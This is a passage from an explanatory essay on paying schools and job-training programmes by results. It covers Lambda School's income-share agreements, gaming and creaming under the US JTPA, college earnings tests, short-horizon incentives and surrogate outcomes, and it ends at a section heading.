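Founders School collects payment upfront and refunds it if the student falls short. Lambda School, an online coding school that opened in 2017, had the slogan "We don't get paid until you do", and most of its students paid nothing until they had a well-paid job.

The fullest official account is the 2024 *Consent Order* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending. The school and its chief executive, Austen Allred, agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

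Students could pay about $20,000 up front for a course of six to nine months, or sign an *income-share agreement* and pay later out of their earnings. Between 2017 and 2023 the school signed more than 11,000 of these agreements. A graduate who earned more than $50,000 a year in a related job owed 17% of pre-tax income each month. Graduates stopped paying after 24 monthly payments or once they had paid $30,000, and the agreement lapsed after five years even if they had reached neither limit.

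Under the agreement, only some increases in a graduate's salary raised the payments. A graduate who went from $30,000 to $45,000 a year owed nothing. One who just passed $50,000 owed about $708 a month, or $17,000 in all. Payments reached the cap at a salary of about $88,000, so the holder of the agreement gained nothing extra if a graduate earned more than that. Any school that relied on these payments for its income would concentrate on getting people past $50,000.

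The CFPB found that Lambda sold many of the agreements to investors soon after students signed them, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each. Lambda made far more from these sales than from graduates' payments on the agreements it kept. Graduates who completed their payments paid about $24,000 on average. A ten-point rise in the job-placement rate would therefore have been worth roughly $2,400 per student, but that gain would have gone to the investor once Lambda had sold the agreement.

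The school also advertised much better results than it achieved. From 2017 to 2019 it claimed that employers hired 86% of its students within six months, and later it claimed at least 71%, but it reported about 50% to investors. For 2020 graduates, the rate in the first half of 2021 was about 30%. Allred once announced a 100% placement rate for a group of students and later acknowledged in a private message that the group was one person. According to the CFPB, the company recognised internally that it could become profitable by enrolling more students each month and placing fewer than half of them.

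The order permanently barred the company from consumer lending and barred Allred from student lending for ten years. It cancelled the agreements of some graduates who hadn't made a payment in the past year, and removed the finance charge for some others. The company paid a penalty of only $64,235, because it couldn't afford more, and Allred paid $100,000.

*Fast Crimes at Lambda School*, a long and hostile history of the company, argues that income-share agreements can't work well for anyone. A school that depends on them can turn away the applicants most likely to struggle, who are often those who most need to study without paying first. Or it can charge them more, and the agreement starts to look like an expensive loan. The first option is another case of creaming, and the argument is plausible for a school that keeps its agreements.

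But Lambda sought students with little money and no coding experience, and nearly half had no degree or professional qualification. Selling the agreements may help explain this, because a school that is paid at the start has less reason to choose students carefully or teach them well. So Lambda's failure isn't good evidence about what happens when a school actually depends on its graduates' pay. It is better evidence that parents and students should check who loses money if a graduate fails, and when.

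*Fast Crimes at Lambda School* also gives an example of an outcome being mistaken for an impact. The school's front page featured a woman who "went from stay at home mom" to a job as a software engineer at Amazon, but she had been a professional programmer for seven years before she had children.

### How federal job training rewarded quick results

The best evidence on tying payment to earnings comes from a much larger programme, set up under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982. The Act created more than 600 local centres across the United States to train people with low incomes. They offered courses in job skills, subsidised work at private firms, and help finding a job. Congress wanted the centres to have an impact, that is, to raise people's earnings above what they would otherwise have been.

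Impact was too expensive to measure routinely, and the answer would have taken years to arrive. So the government measured outcomes. Courty and Marschke (2011), in *The JTPA Incentive System*, list the main ones for adults between 1987 and 1989:

- the share of people in work on the day they officially left the programme
- the average wage of those who had jobs on that day
- the centre's spending per person placed in a job
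- employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks after leaving

States compared each centre's results with a standard, which they could adjust for the local economy and the people it served. Centres that beat their standards got extra money. In 1987 the average award was 7% of a centre's budget and the largest was nearly 60%. Up to 30% of an award could go to staff pay, but Courty and Marschke found little evidence that managers paid large bonuses. The money mostly let a centre do more, and mayors liked to boast about winning it.

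The measures covered only people who had officially left during the year, and staff could keep someone enrolled for up to 90 days after the training ended. This loophole gave staff some control over when the government measured that person's results.

Suppose the standard for an award is 60% in work. In late June, just before the year closes, 100 people have left a centre and 62 of them have jobs. Five more have finished their training and are still looking for work. If the centre reports them now, its rate falls to 62 out of 105, or 59%, and it misses the award. If it waits until July, it keeps its 62%. A centre with 75 out of 100 in work would instead report its jobless trainees at once. It could report ten, still finish on 68%, and start the new year without them.

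Centres did time exits in this way. Courty and Marschke (2004) found, in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, that the practice harmed the programme's true goal. Moving a date in a file doesn't itself change what anyone learned, so the harm suggests that the practice took up time and effort that would otherwise have gone into helping people.

### How much creaming there was

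Critics of JTPA mostly worried that centres would enrol the people who were easiest to place in jobs, and some evidence suggests they did. In Tennessee in 1987, 70.7% of people who enrolled found jobs. A study that Heckman and colleagues cite estimated that the rate would have been 61.6% if eligible people had joined at random.

Staff were not responsible for all of that nine-point gap. Many eligible people had steady, badly paid jobs and little interest in training, and many of the least educated had never heard of the programme. Heckman and Smith used data from four centres to separate the stages between eligibility and enrolment. Even among people a centre had accepted, those who were Black, poorer, out of work for longer or without a high school diploma were less likely to end up enrolled. Staff had the most influence at that stage, so these differences look more like creaming, although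 some of those people may have dropped out by choice.

In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured applicants with low expected earnings, even though this hurt the centre's figures, apparently because they wanted to help the people who were worst off. This was only one of more than 600 centres, but it is a reminder that what staff already care about can outweigh an incentive.

Heckman and colleagues used a national experiment to test whether creaming wasted money. At 16 centres, researchers randomly assigned applicants either to the programme or to a control group that couldn't use it for 18 months. The experiment could give average impacts for groups but couldn't show how much each person gained, because nobody can observe what the same person would earn both with and without training. So Heckman and colleagues assumed that training might raise people's earnings but wouldn't change how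 they ranked by earnings. They could then use the earnings of the person in the middle of the trained group to estimate what the person in the middle of the control group would have earned with training.

On that assumption, women in the bottom fifth gained nothing, because they had no earnings in those 18 months with or without the programme. Nearly all women between there and the 90th percentile gained about $800. The pattern for men was less clear but also fairly flat over much of the range. If a woman at the 80th percentile gains about as much as one at the 40th, a centre that prefers the first reduces the total gain only slightly. Heckman and colleagues conclude that the case against creaming has to rest on fairness. The law had asked centres to serve those who "can benefit from, and are most in need of" training, but these are not always the same people.

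Nobody has comparable evidence for a school like Founders. Its strongest applicants might gain the most, because they are ready to use expert help, or the least, because they would have found that help themselves.

### Whether the measures tracked the gains

The experiment also allowed a direct test of the measures. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, sorted people into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education, welfare receipt and training centre. For each group they calculated the average result on a JTPA measure and the impact of the programme according to the experiment. Then they fitted a line:

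impact = a + b × measure

If the measures had pointed centres towards the people who would gain most, b would have been clearly positive. Four measures and four kinds of impact (earnings and employment, over 18 and 30 months) gave 16 lines for women and 16 for men. The slope b was negative in 15 of the women's lines and five of the men's. Most of these slopes could easily be due to chance, and no measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in impact. The line that explained the most had a negative slope, with groups of women who left with higher hourly wages having gained less employment from the programme.

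Among men, groups with more people in work 13 weeks after leaving tended to gain more over 30 months, though the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In general, however, measuring at 13 weeks gave a weaker link than measuring on the day people left.

Some of this weakness must come from noise, because the experiment gave only rough estimates of impact for small groups, and rough estimates would correlate poorly with any measure. Even so, a strong positive link looks unlikely for the share of women in work when they left. Groups where that share was ten percentage points higher had 18-month earnings gains that were about $12 lower, with a margin of error of roughly $185 either way. The true margin is probably wider, because most people belong to several groups. Luck should also have made the measures look better than they were, since a good year for the trainees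 in a group would raise both the measure and the estimated impact.

A plausible reason for the poor results is that good training often leads people to get more training. Someone who finishes a basic course and enrols at a community college earns little for a while and counts as a failure at 13 weeks. Six other studies fit this explanation fairly well. Four found the same weak or perverse relationship as in JTPA, and two were mixed. The most favourable results came from a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. It prepared similar people for one job in demand, so few had much reason to go on studying.

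The JTPA analysis acknowledges an important limit. It examines whom the standards encouraged centres to serve, but not whether the standards made lazy centres work harder, which was one of the main arguments for having them. Perhaps the standards did make those centres work harder, and everyone gained a little.

Barnow and Smith (2004) reviewed the wider evidence in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*. Most of it concerned how the standards failed to get staff to raise average impact and led to creaming and strategic behaviour. Koning and Heinrich (2013) note some evidence that paying contractors for results raises measured performance, though often with distortions. They also note that some governments have gone back to fixed payments.

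*A General Test of Gaming*, by Courty and Marschke, comes closest to a pure test of Goodhart's law. They reasoned that if people game a measure, its correlation with the organisation's true goal should fall once rewards depend on it. They compared the correlation before and after that point in a public organisation, and the data were consistent with a fall. A measure could also be bad from the start, as some of the JTPA measures may have been, but a correlation that weakens only after rewards begin is much harder to explain without Goodhart's law.

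Congress has replaced the programme twice. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 used measures similar to the old ones, such as whether people found unsubsidised work and whether they were still employed six months later. Its successor, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, measures employment in the second and fourth quarters after people leave, and median earnings in the second quarter. It also covers credentials, measurable progress in skills during training, and how well centres serve employers. A statistical model adjusts the targets for local conditions and for the people served.

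These measures are still outcomes, but credit for skills and credentials should help with the community-college problem, because a trainee's progress can now count before they earn a pay cheque. Results in the second and fourth quarters after someone leaves are also harder to manipulate than results on the day they leave, though staff still have some influence over when the counting starts.

### The earnings test for American colleges

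In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law, applied a similar idea to higher education. It requires a degree programme's graduates to earn more than a comparison group meant to represent people who never took the programme.

For an undergraduate degree, the government takes students who received federal aid, finished the programme, and are four years past finishing. It leaves out anyone who is studying again or not working. The programme fails for that year if

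median earnings of these graduates < median earnings of workers aged 25 to 34 with only a high school diploma

The second figure normally comes from the college's own state, but it is national if most of the college's students come from elsewhere. For graduate programmes, the comparison is with workers who have only a bachelor's degree, and it uses the lowest of three medians: all such workers in the state, those in the same field in the state, and those in the same field nationally.

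A programme that fails once has to warn its students, and one that fails in two years out of three loses access to federal student loans for at least two years. The law took effect in July 2026 and leaves out undergraduate certificates, but in January 2026 a negotiating committee convened by the Department of Education agreed on draft rules that would include them. It is too early to see how colleges will respond.

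The benchmark is a rough estimate of the missing column in the table of schools X and Y. Suppose the median for high school graduates in a state is $36,000. One programme attracts confident, well-connected students who would have earned $42,000 without it. Its graduates earn $40,000, so it passes, even though it has apparently cost them $2,000 a year. Another programme takes people who would have earned $25,000 and raises their earnings by $10,000, but it fails because $35,000 is still below the median.

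Age also puts some colleges at a disadvantage. A typical student who finishes a bachelor's degree at 22 is 26 when the government measures earnings, while the comparison group includes people up to age 34, many of whom have had more years of raises.

Like JTPA's wage measure, the test leaves out people without jobs. If 60 of 100 graduates can't find work and the other 40 have median earnings of $41,000, the programme passes easily. The test also leaves out dropouts, so a college could raise its median by letting weaker students leave before they finish. Leaving out people who have gone on to further study is more sensible, because it keeps a programme whose best students go to medical school from looking like a failure.

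Few ordinary bachelor's programmes are likely to fail, since most of their graduates earn well above the benchmark. Associate degrees, and subjects such as early childhood education and the arts, are at greater risk. A college with a programme just below the line might improve its teaching or find students better placements. It might also admit fewer people who seem likely to earn little, or close the programme. In the Texas schools, a threshold did good when teaching was a practical way to reach it, and the same may be true here. But better teaching won't make nurseries pay well, and a low wage for looking after small children doesn't mean the work is worth little to others.

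Weisbrod (2025), in *Incentivizing Higher Education Outcomes*, makes a general case against strong financial rewards in higher education. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom, he expects the rewarded tasks to crowd out the rest, and he adds that colleges often report the figures themselves. One of his examples is the share of American college grades that were an A or A-minus, which rose from about 15% in the late 1930s to 44% some 80 years later. He prefers using several measures with weak incentives attached.

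Supporters of the earnings test have good replies to some of this. The earnings data come from government records, so a professor can't raise the figures by grading generously. Four years is much longer than 13 weeks. The test is also a minimum standard, so a college that already meets it gains nothing under the test by steering philosophy students into banking. Supporters often call it a "do no harm" rule, on the grounds that students shouldn't borrow for a degree that leaves the typical graduate earning less than someone who never enrolled.

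Their best argument, though, concerns lending. A lender needs to know whether borrowers can repay, which depends on how much they earn, whatever the reason. If graduates make $35,000 and owe a great deal, the loan is risky even when the programme raised their earnings by $10,000. Outcomes are therefore a reasonable basis for lending decisions, but they become misleading when people assume that the programmes that passed the test teach well. Lawmakers seem to have wanted the test both to guide lending and to identify good teaching.

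### England's looser link

England collects similar data but attaches fewer consequences to it. The government matches university records to tax records and publishes graduates' median earnings by subject and university, one, three, five and ten years after they finish. Applicants can look up these figures, and newspapers use them.

In 2022 the regulator, the Office for Students, set minimum standards based on other measures. At least 80% of full-time students on a first degree should continue into a second year, and at least 75% should finish. At least 60% should be in professional or managerial work, further study or another positive outcome 15 months after graduating. A job counts only if it falls into the right category, whatever it pays, so a museum assistant on a low salary can count as a success. The regulator considers a university's context before deciding whether to act, so falling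 below a threshold doesn't automatically bring a penalty.

English student loans somewhat resemble Lambda's agreements. People who started university from 2023 pay 9% of their income above £25,000, and the government writes off whatever remains after 40 years. But the university receives its full fee at the start, and taxpayers cover the loss if its graduates earn little. The university therefore has no direct financial reason to teach in ways that raise graduates' pay or to turn away applicants who seem unlikely to earn much.

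English data also show how far an outcome can differ from an impact. In 2018 the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute in London, compared people who had gone to university with people who had reasonable school exam results but hadn't gone. At 29, the men who had gone earned about 25% more, and the women over 50% more. After adjusting for differences such as school grades and family background, the researchers estimated that university raised earnings by about 6% for men and 26% for women. An applicant who saw only the unadjusted figures would think that university raised men's pay roughly four times as much as it probably did.

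## Why short time horizons favour some outcomes

The English comparison of graduates and non-graduates used their pay at age 29. At 22, when the graduates had barely started work and the others had several years of experience, university would probably have looked like a poor choice. A short horizon favours choices that pay off early, and it can do this in four ways. Some benefits arrive after the deadline. Some good choices cost money before they bring any in. One path can earn less than another at first and more later. And a fixed target can change how much risk is worth taking, regardless of a gamble's average return.

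### Two ventures

Suppose two students start businesses on their first day at Founders School. Student A resells phone accessories, and student B builds booking software for dentists. The table shows their gross profit in thousands of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, profit that year | 200 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| A, total so far | 200 | 500 | 800 | 1,100 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
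| B, profit that year | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| B, total so far | 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 1,500 | 3,500 |

At graduation, A has passed $1 million and the school keeps the tuition. B has made half the target, so B's family gets $600,000 back. About ten months into the fifth year, B's total overtakes A's, and by the end of the sixth year it is more than twice A's.

B's yearly profit was already higher than A's in the fourth year. A buyer comparing the two firms at graduation might well have paid more for B, which counts as a failure under the guarantee.

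B benefits from hindsight in the table, because nobody in year two could have known that the software would make $2 million in year six. Most ventures that earn nothing for two years continue to earn nothing.

### Deadlines, discounting and impatience

It is tempting to call anyone who prefers A impatient, but there are other reasons to prefer it.

With a four-year horizon, profit after graduation doesn't count, so A wins by $600,000.

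*Discounting* reduces the weight of later money gradually. If x₁ is the profit in year one, x₂ the profit in year two, and so on, discounting at a yearly rate r gives a total of

x₁ + x₂/(1 + r) + x₃/(1 + r)² + …

Investors discount later profits because money in hand can earn interest and a business may fail before the later profits arrive. At a discount rate of 10% a year, B's $2 million in year six counts as about $1.24 million. Over six years, B is still worth $2.31 million and A $1.34 million. The rate would have to exceed 41% a year for A to be worth more. But with a four-year horizon, A is worth more even at a rate of zero.

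*Impatience* is a person's preference for getting money sooner just because it is sooner. An impatient student might act as if r were 50% and pick A even with no deadline. A very patient guide might also recommend A, to avoid a refund. Talking about the future might change the student's mind but wouldn't change the guide's, because the guide already knows that B will probably make more in the end.

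The school could compare students under the guarantee with students outside it, such as those who join as sophomores. If both groups choose ventures like A equally often, the deadline probably isn't the cause. This would be a rough check, since there will be few students and the same staff will advise all of them.

### Benefits that arrive late

Suppose a student could spend a free month at the end of the final year either learning to read contracts or doing nothing. Neither choice changes the student's profit by graduation. If careful reading saves the student $200,000 at age 30, nobody gets credit for it under the guarantee, so busy staff have no financial reason to teach it.

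For founders, the delay can be very long. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), by Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones, J. Daniel Kim and Javier Miranda, used US census and tax records to study 2.7 million people who founded companies between 2007 and 2014. The founders were 42 on average when they started, and those behind the fastest-growing one in 1,000 companies were 45. A 50-year-old founder was nearly twice as likely as a 30-year-old to build one of these fastest-growing companies, and founders in their early twenties had the lowest chance. Experience in the same narrow industry also predicted success.

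If Founders School teaches its students well, much of the benefit may come decades after they leave. But the study doesn't show that teenagers should wait to start a business. Older founders have more savings and contacts as well as more knowledge, and some of them presumably learned from a business that failed when they were 20. The records also cover only firms that hired someone, and Eliason would rather his students reached $1 million without employees, so a teenager could meet the school's target with a business that the study's records would not include.

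Late benefits can matter even when the delay is only months. Between 1999 and 2003, Detroit's welfare-to-work programme sent people to non-profit contractors, who were meant to get them into work quickly. After a week of orientation, the contractors spent little on anything except job placement. About three-quarters of the people who found a job did so within six weeks, and one job in five was with a temporary-help agency. On the day someone starts work, a temporary job and a regular job both count as one placement.

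Autor and Houseman (2010) found in *Do Temporary-Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?* that the two kinds of job had very different results. In most districts the city rotated new participants among the local contractors, so the contractor a person got was a matter of chance. Some contractors relied on temporary agencies much more than others. Autor and Houseman used these differences, across 37,161 spells in the programme, to estimate the effect of each kind of job on people whose placement depended on their contractor.

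Over the next two years or so, a regular job raised earnings by $493 a quarter, or about 50%, while a temporary job lowered them by $235. That loss was only weakly significant, but the estimates ruled out a gain of more than $5 a quarter. Regular jobs often lasted or led to others that did, whereas temporary jobs mostly led to more temporary work, which crowded out regular employment.

The contractors couldn't have discovered this from their own files. They had no access to wage records, and they followed up only the people they had placed, and only for a short time. When Autor and Houseman interviewed them, the contractors disagreed among themselves about whether temporary jobs helped.

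A longer follow-up alone wouldn't have been enough. In a simple comparison over the same seven quarters, people who had taken temporary jobs earned $407 a quarter more than people who had found no job, but they were presumably more employable to begin with. Other American and European studies have mostly found that temporary jobs help, and the Detroit results may not apply to people who would have taken one whichever contractor they had. Still, the harm appeared in the first few quarters, so the contractors needed better comparisons more than decades of data.

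### Costs that come first

People have no reason to pursue a benefit that comes too late to change the measured result, but they do have a reason to avoid an early cost, because it makes that result worse. In the first two years, for example, B's owner gives up $500,000 that a business like A would have made.

Training for unemployed people has the same problem. People on a course often stop looking for work, which economists call a *lock-in effect*, and may fall behind those who kept applying. Help with job searches gets people into work at once but teaches them little. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 857 estimates from 207 studies of these and other kinds of programme. The table compares training with job-search help at different times after a programme ended. The first two rows give the average effect on the employment rate, in percentage points. The last two give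 the share of estimates, on any outcome, that were positive and statistically significant.

| | Up to 1 year | 1 to 2 years | Over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, effect on employment | 2.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Job-search help, effect on employment | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Training, clearly positive results | 35% | 54% | 67% |
| Job-search help, clearly positive results | 53% | 63% | 43% |

An official who had to show a clear success within a year would have had good reason to choose job-search help, but would have done better with training if given three years. Training's average effect was slightly larger even in the first year, though, and its lead then grew a great deal.

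All these periods start at the end of the programme, so they leave out the weeks or months people spent in training. If they had started at enrolment, training would have looked worse early on.

The 1.1 for job-search help is based on only seven estimates, and the rows mix different countries and kinds of participant, which can distort comparisons between periods. When Card and colleagues compared early and late results for the same programmes, the rise for training between the first and second periods remained, but the apparent rise in the average effect of subsidised private jobs, from 1.1 points to 21.1, disappeared. Few of the studies counted costs, though, and job-search help did relatively well for disadvantaged people, so it may often be the better use of a small budget.

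Every quarter, company managers face costs that come before the benefits. A firm that spends $10 million on research usually has to subtract all of it from that year's profit, even if the resulting product will sell for a decade. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and about 55% said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

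The executives were answering a survey, and some of the spending they had in mind may have been wasteful. Many companies also invest for decades, partly because shareholders will pay today for profits they expect later. But most of these executives admitted to researchers that they would give up something useful to meet a target on time, so the real figure is unlikely to be much lower.

Founders School measures gross profit, which removes part of this pressure, because a student with enough money could pay a developer for two years without lowering the total. But a student who spends an afternoon working on the software still makes no sales that afternoon.

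The school does plan one early delay to profit, by having students study for months before they start a business. Eliason told The OSVerse that he expects them to be "pissed" at him because they will want to start making software straight away, but he thinks the software will never work without the study. A four-year programme leaves plenty of time for the benefits of a few months of study to outweigh the delay. The school would find it harder to keep to this plan with a student who joined late, or in the third year of a class that had fallen behind.

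### Paths that cross

Sometimes two choices both pay off before the deadline, but which one pays more changes later. The clearest example is the choice between vocational education, which prepares people for a particular trade, and general education.

Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015), in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, used a survey of adults from the mid-1990s to compare men who had finished at least secondary school. In 11 countries with large vocational systems, their basic estimate is that at 16 a man with a general education was 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than one with a vocational education. The gap narrowed by 2.1 points every ten years, so

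−6.9 + 2.1 × (49 − 16)/10 ≈ 0

and the two groups were level at 49. After that, men with a general education were more likely to be in work. The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where apprenticeships are common. It was absent in the United States and three other countries with small vocational systems.

The age at which the paths cross depends on what is measured. In a much larger German sample from 2006, they crossed at around 30 for pay and at 43 for employment, though the employment estimate left out occupations in which most workers often stand. A government that compared the two kinds of schooling at age 25 would prefer the vocational kind on both measures. At 35 it would still prefer the vocational kind on employment, but not on pay.

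Older tradesmen might stop working simply because they wear out or choose to retire. To test this, Hanushek and colleagues also looked at Austrian men who lost their jobs when a plant closed, and matched 3,417 of them to similar men who kept theirs. The records didn't show what kind of education the men had, so the researchers used blue-collar work as a proxy for vocational training. Blue-collar workers recovered better than white-collar workers below age 50, but worse above it. A wish to retire doesn't easily explain the worse recovery, since the men hadn't chosen to leave their jobs.

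The main comparison is between men of different ages at one time, which is a weakness because today's 20-year-olds may not fare at 60 as today's 60-year-olds do. The size of the early advantage is also uncertain, because different kinds of boys may choose each track.

Even over a whole working life, higher early earnings can outweigh higher later ones. Hanushek and colleagues added up earnings from age 16, discounted at 3% a year. The total was 24% higher for general education in Germany and 6% higher in Denmark, but 8% higher for vocational education in Switzerland. The two totals were equal at a discount rate of 9.6% in Germany, 5.4% in Denmark and 1% in Switzerland. So a patient German who planned for a full career would choose general education, while a patient Swiss person would probably choose an apprenticeship. Someone who counted earnings only up to age 25 would choose the apprenticeship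 in either country, however patient they were.

Technical degrees in the United States follow a milder version of this pattern. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, found that graduates in applied subjects such as computer science, engineering and business have their biggest earnings advantage when they start work, and that it then shrinks quickly. An earlier version, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), estimated that the advantage for applied science and engineering degrees falls by more than half in the first ten years.

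They explain this as a race between learning and obsolescence. As a rough illustration, suppose a worker knows 100 useful things and learns ten more each year. In a job where 5% of this knowledge goes out of date each year, the total rises towards 200. In a job where 10% goes out of date, the worker loses ten things a year and stays at 100 for an entire career. Experience adds much less to pay in the second job, even though the worker learns just as much.

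The most able graduates seem to respond to this. Young people with test scores one standard deviation higher were 5 percentage points more likely to work in a technical job at 24, but no more likely by 40. Deming and Noray argue that fast learners gain more in fields where their knowledge accumulates.

These earnings paths converge but may not cross, because the long-run payoff to an applied degree is still high. A student who looked only at starting salaries would overestimate the benefit of an engineering degree but might still be right to choose it.

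### How a threshold changes the value of risk

In ice hockey, a team that is one goal down with a minute left often swaps its goalkeeper for an extra attacker. The other side is then more likely to score, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. A team that is a goal ahead would be foolish to do this.

The guarantee can reward a late gamble for the same reason, as it did with the student stuck at $700,000. Suppose a student in the final year expects to finish with $800,000, and the possible results follow a bell curve around that figure. The standard deviation is $100,000 under a cautious plan and $300,000 under a bold plan with the same average. A second student expects to finish with $1.2 million and has the same two options.

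| Expected total at graduation | Chance of $1 million, cautious plan | Chance of $1 million, bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | 2% | 25% |
| $1.2 million | 98% | 75% |

Neither plan is better on average. The target makes boldness attractive to those below it and caution attractive to those above it.

The deadline matters as much as the target amount. If the deadline were a year later and the first student expected to make another $400,000 in that time, their expected total would be $1.2 million. If the spread of results stayed about the same, the cautious plan would become the better way to reach the target, even though the student's business and abilities had not changed.

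A late gamble could do the most damage to a venture like B, which has made $100,000 after three years and will still be far short after another good year. If the gamble fails, B could lose the $3 million it would have made in the two years after graduation.

It is less clear how often people behave like this. In 1996 Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks reported that American investment fund managers who were behind at mid-year tended to take more risk in the second half, apparently to improve their annual ranking. When Jeffrey Busse later repeated the test with daily data, the pattern largely disappeared. Teenagers may also have reasons to protect a business they like, regardless of what the school has promised their parents.

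### Six months at a time

People can choose short horizons even when they have no deadline. Eliason told The OSVerse that for years he would get obsessed with a subject, dig into it for about six months, and then launch a course or product that made a few hundred thousand dollars in a couple of months. That covered his costs until the next obsession. After each success, he said, he could either start "the long slow slog" of making it ten times bigger or "goof off for six months and then do this again".

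He began to doubt this way of working in autumn 2025. Some people who had taken his course on building software with AI had since built products or larger education businesses, while he had moved on. He also decided that he definitely wouldn't advise his own children to treat opportunities as he had.

It is hard to say how much he gave up, because he could easily see the people who had committed themselves and done well, but those who had failed would have been much less visible. He also spent a year and a half writing science fiction, which wasn't going to earn him a living. A founder in the middle of a long slog would have had trouble doing that.

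None of this sounds much like impatience, and no refund depended on his six months. A later deadline wouldn't have cured his fear of failing at something big, and an earlier one might have helped by forcing him to choose a project and stay with it. Four years on one business would be a long commitment for someone with his habits, but whether it is a short horizon depends on how long the benefits take to arrive.

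Eliason says one advantage of joining a large organisation like Alpha is that he feels less "immediate profitability pressure" than he would on his own. That benefit seems odd at a school that promises $1 million by graduation, but he can plan further ahead because someone else is paying the bills.

### What early money is good for

A student who insists on early sales will sometimes abandon a good idea, but will also waste less time on bad ones, such as Eliason's first start-up.

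The two ventures show what an early warning can be worth. Suppose B has only a 30% chance of working and otherwise makes nothing. Its average six-year total is then $1.05 million, well below A's $1.7 million. But a student who learns after two years that B has failed can switch to a business like A and still make $1.1 million by the end of year six. In thousands of dollars, the average becomes

0.3 × 3,500 + 0.7 × 1,100 = 1,820

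so B is worth trying after all. If the student needs three years to find out, the average falls to 1,610 and A is the better choice. Learning a year sooner is therefore worth $210,000.

The student couldn't get this warning from profit, because B earns nothing in its first two years even when it is going to succeed. The student would need other evidence, such as whether dentists keep using a free trial. Under the guarantee, the student would have made exactly $500,000 by graduation either way, from B if it worked or from the replacement if it didn't.

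Earning money early also gives students more choices. As a student, Eliason realized he could live somewhere like Argentina or Thailand on the $2,000 a month he made from freelance writing. This meant he didn't have to take a job he disliked and could keep learning about business. He used to advise young people who wanted to skip college to make some money online before telling their parents, because the parents would then be easier to persuade.

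In the same way, a student could run A for two years and use the $500,000 to build B without investors. But Eliason's later career is a warning about this plan, since the money from each short project mostly gave him time to start another.

Long horizons also have a practical problem, because nobody can check the results in time to use them. If a school promised students who were 14 in 2026 that they would be successful at 45, it would have no useful evidence until 2057, when most of the staff would have retired. Marriages, illnesses, recessions and luck would also have affected the students' incomes, so it would be very hard to tell what the school had contributed. With a target at 18, parents can at least see whether the school kept its promise, and staff can change the programme while they still work there.

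Fast technical change is another reason to take money early. Suppose that every year there is a chance h that a new technology wipes out a student's business. Profit in year six has to survive five of these risks, so B's $2 million is worth

$2 million × (1 − h)⁵

on average. This is the same arithmetic as discounting, with a different reason behind it. If both businesses face the same risk, A and B are equally good over six years when h is about 29%. Above that, the student should take the quick money.

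Skills were changing quickly even before the recent advances in AI. In the job advertisements Deming and Noray studied, the share of science and technology vacancies that asked for machine learning or AI skills rose from 3.9% in 2007 to 20.4% in 2019. For its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 large employers, who expected 39% of workers' core skills to change by 2030. That is a large share, but lower than the 44% employers expected in the 2023 edition. These are managers' forecasts, and they are weak evidence of how long a teenager's software business will last.

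Eliason's experience supports taking quick opportunities in AI. He sold his course before the term "vibe coding" existed, when he had hardly any competition, and had recorded an update by October. Someone who had spent three years preparing a perfect version would have missed that period.

But fast change also makes skills learned for quick money go out of date sooner. A student who spends four years mastering one advertising platform may have few useful skills if customers move elsewhere, while one who learned to write well and understand accounts can start again. Hanushek and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the differences between countries. In Switzerland, where vocational education paid more over a lifetime, the economy grew by only 1.1% a year per person between 1970 and 2000. Germany and Denmark, where general education paid more, grew about twice as fast. Three countries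 are too few to settle the matter, but if the explanation is right, rapid change is a reason to shorten many business plans and to spend longer on general education.

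## When early results predict later ones

Since a school can't wait decades to judge its teaching, it needs an early result that predicts the later one. Medical researchers call such a result a *surrogate*. They might judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because finding out whether patients live longer would take years. Profit at 18 could be a surrogate for a successful working life.

A surrogate has to predict the effect of a programme, which is harder than predicting how individuals will do. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the criterion that most researchers still start from:

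W ⊥ Y | S, X

W is whether someone took part in the programme, Y is the later result, S is the surrogate (the early result) and X is the person's background. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". So once we know a person's early result and background, learning whether they took part shouldn't change our forecast of the later result. If profit at 18 met this criterion, Founders School graduates with $500,000 in profit would do as well at 30, on average, as people of similar background who made $500,000 without the school.

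### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose that

early result = skill + coaching

later result = skill

where coaching is any help that raises only the early result. Among students who get no coaching, the early and later results are identical, so the correlation between them is 1. No real surrogate predicts that well.

Now a programme adds 3 points of coaching and removes 1 point of skill, perhaps because the coaching took up lesson time. A student who would have had a skill of 10 now has 9. The early result rises from 10 to 12, and the later result falls from 10 to 9. Anyone who relied on the perfect correlation would have predicted that the later result would rise by 2.

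The early result fails Prentice's criterion because the later result still depends on coaching once the early result is known. An uncoached student with an early result of 12 later gets 12, while a coached student with the same early result gets 9. This is the causal failure from Manheim and Garrabrant's list, with a delay between the early and later results.

A surrogate that fails the criterion can still correctly predict the direction of the later effect. If the programme had added 1 point of skill along with the coaching, the early result would have risen by 4 and the later one by 1. The forecast would have been four times the actual later gain, but an official who relied on it would still have been right to fund the programme.

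### The heart drugs that worked

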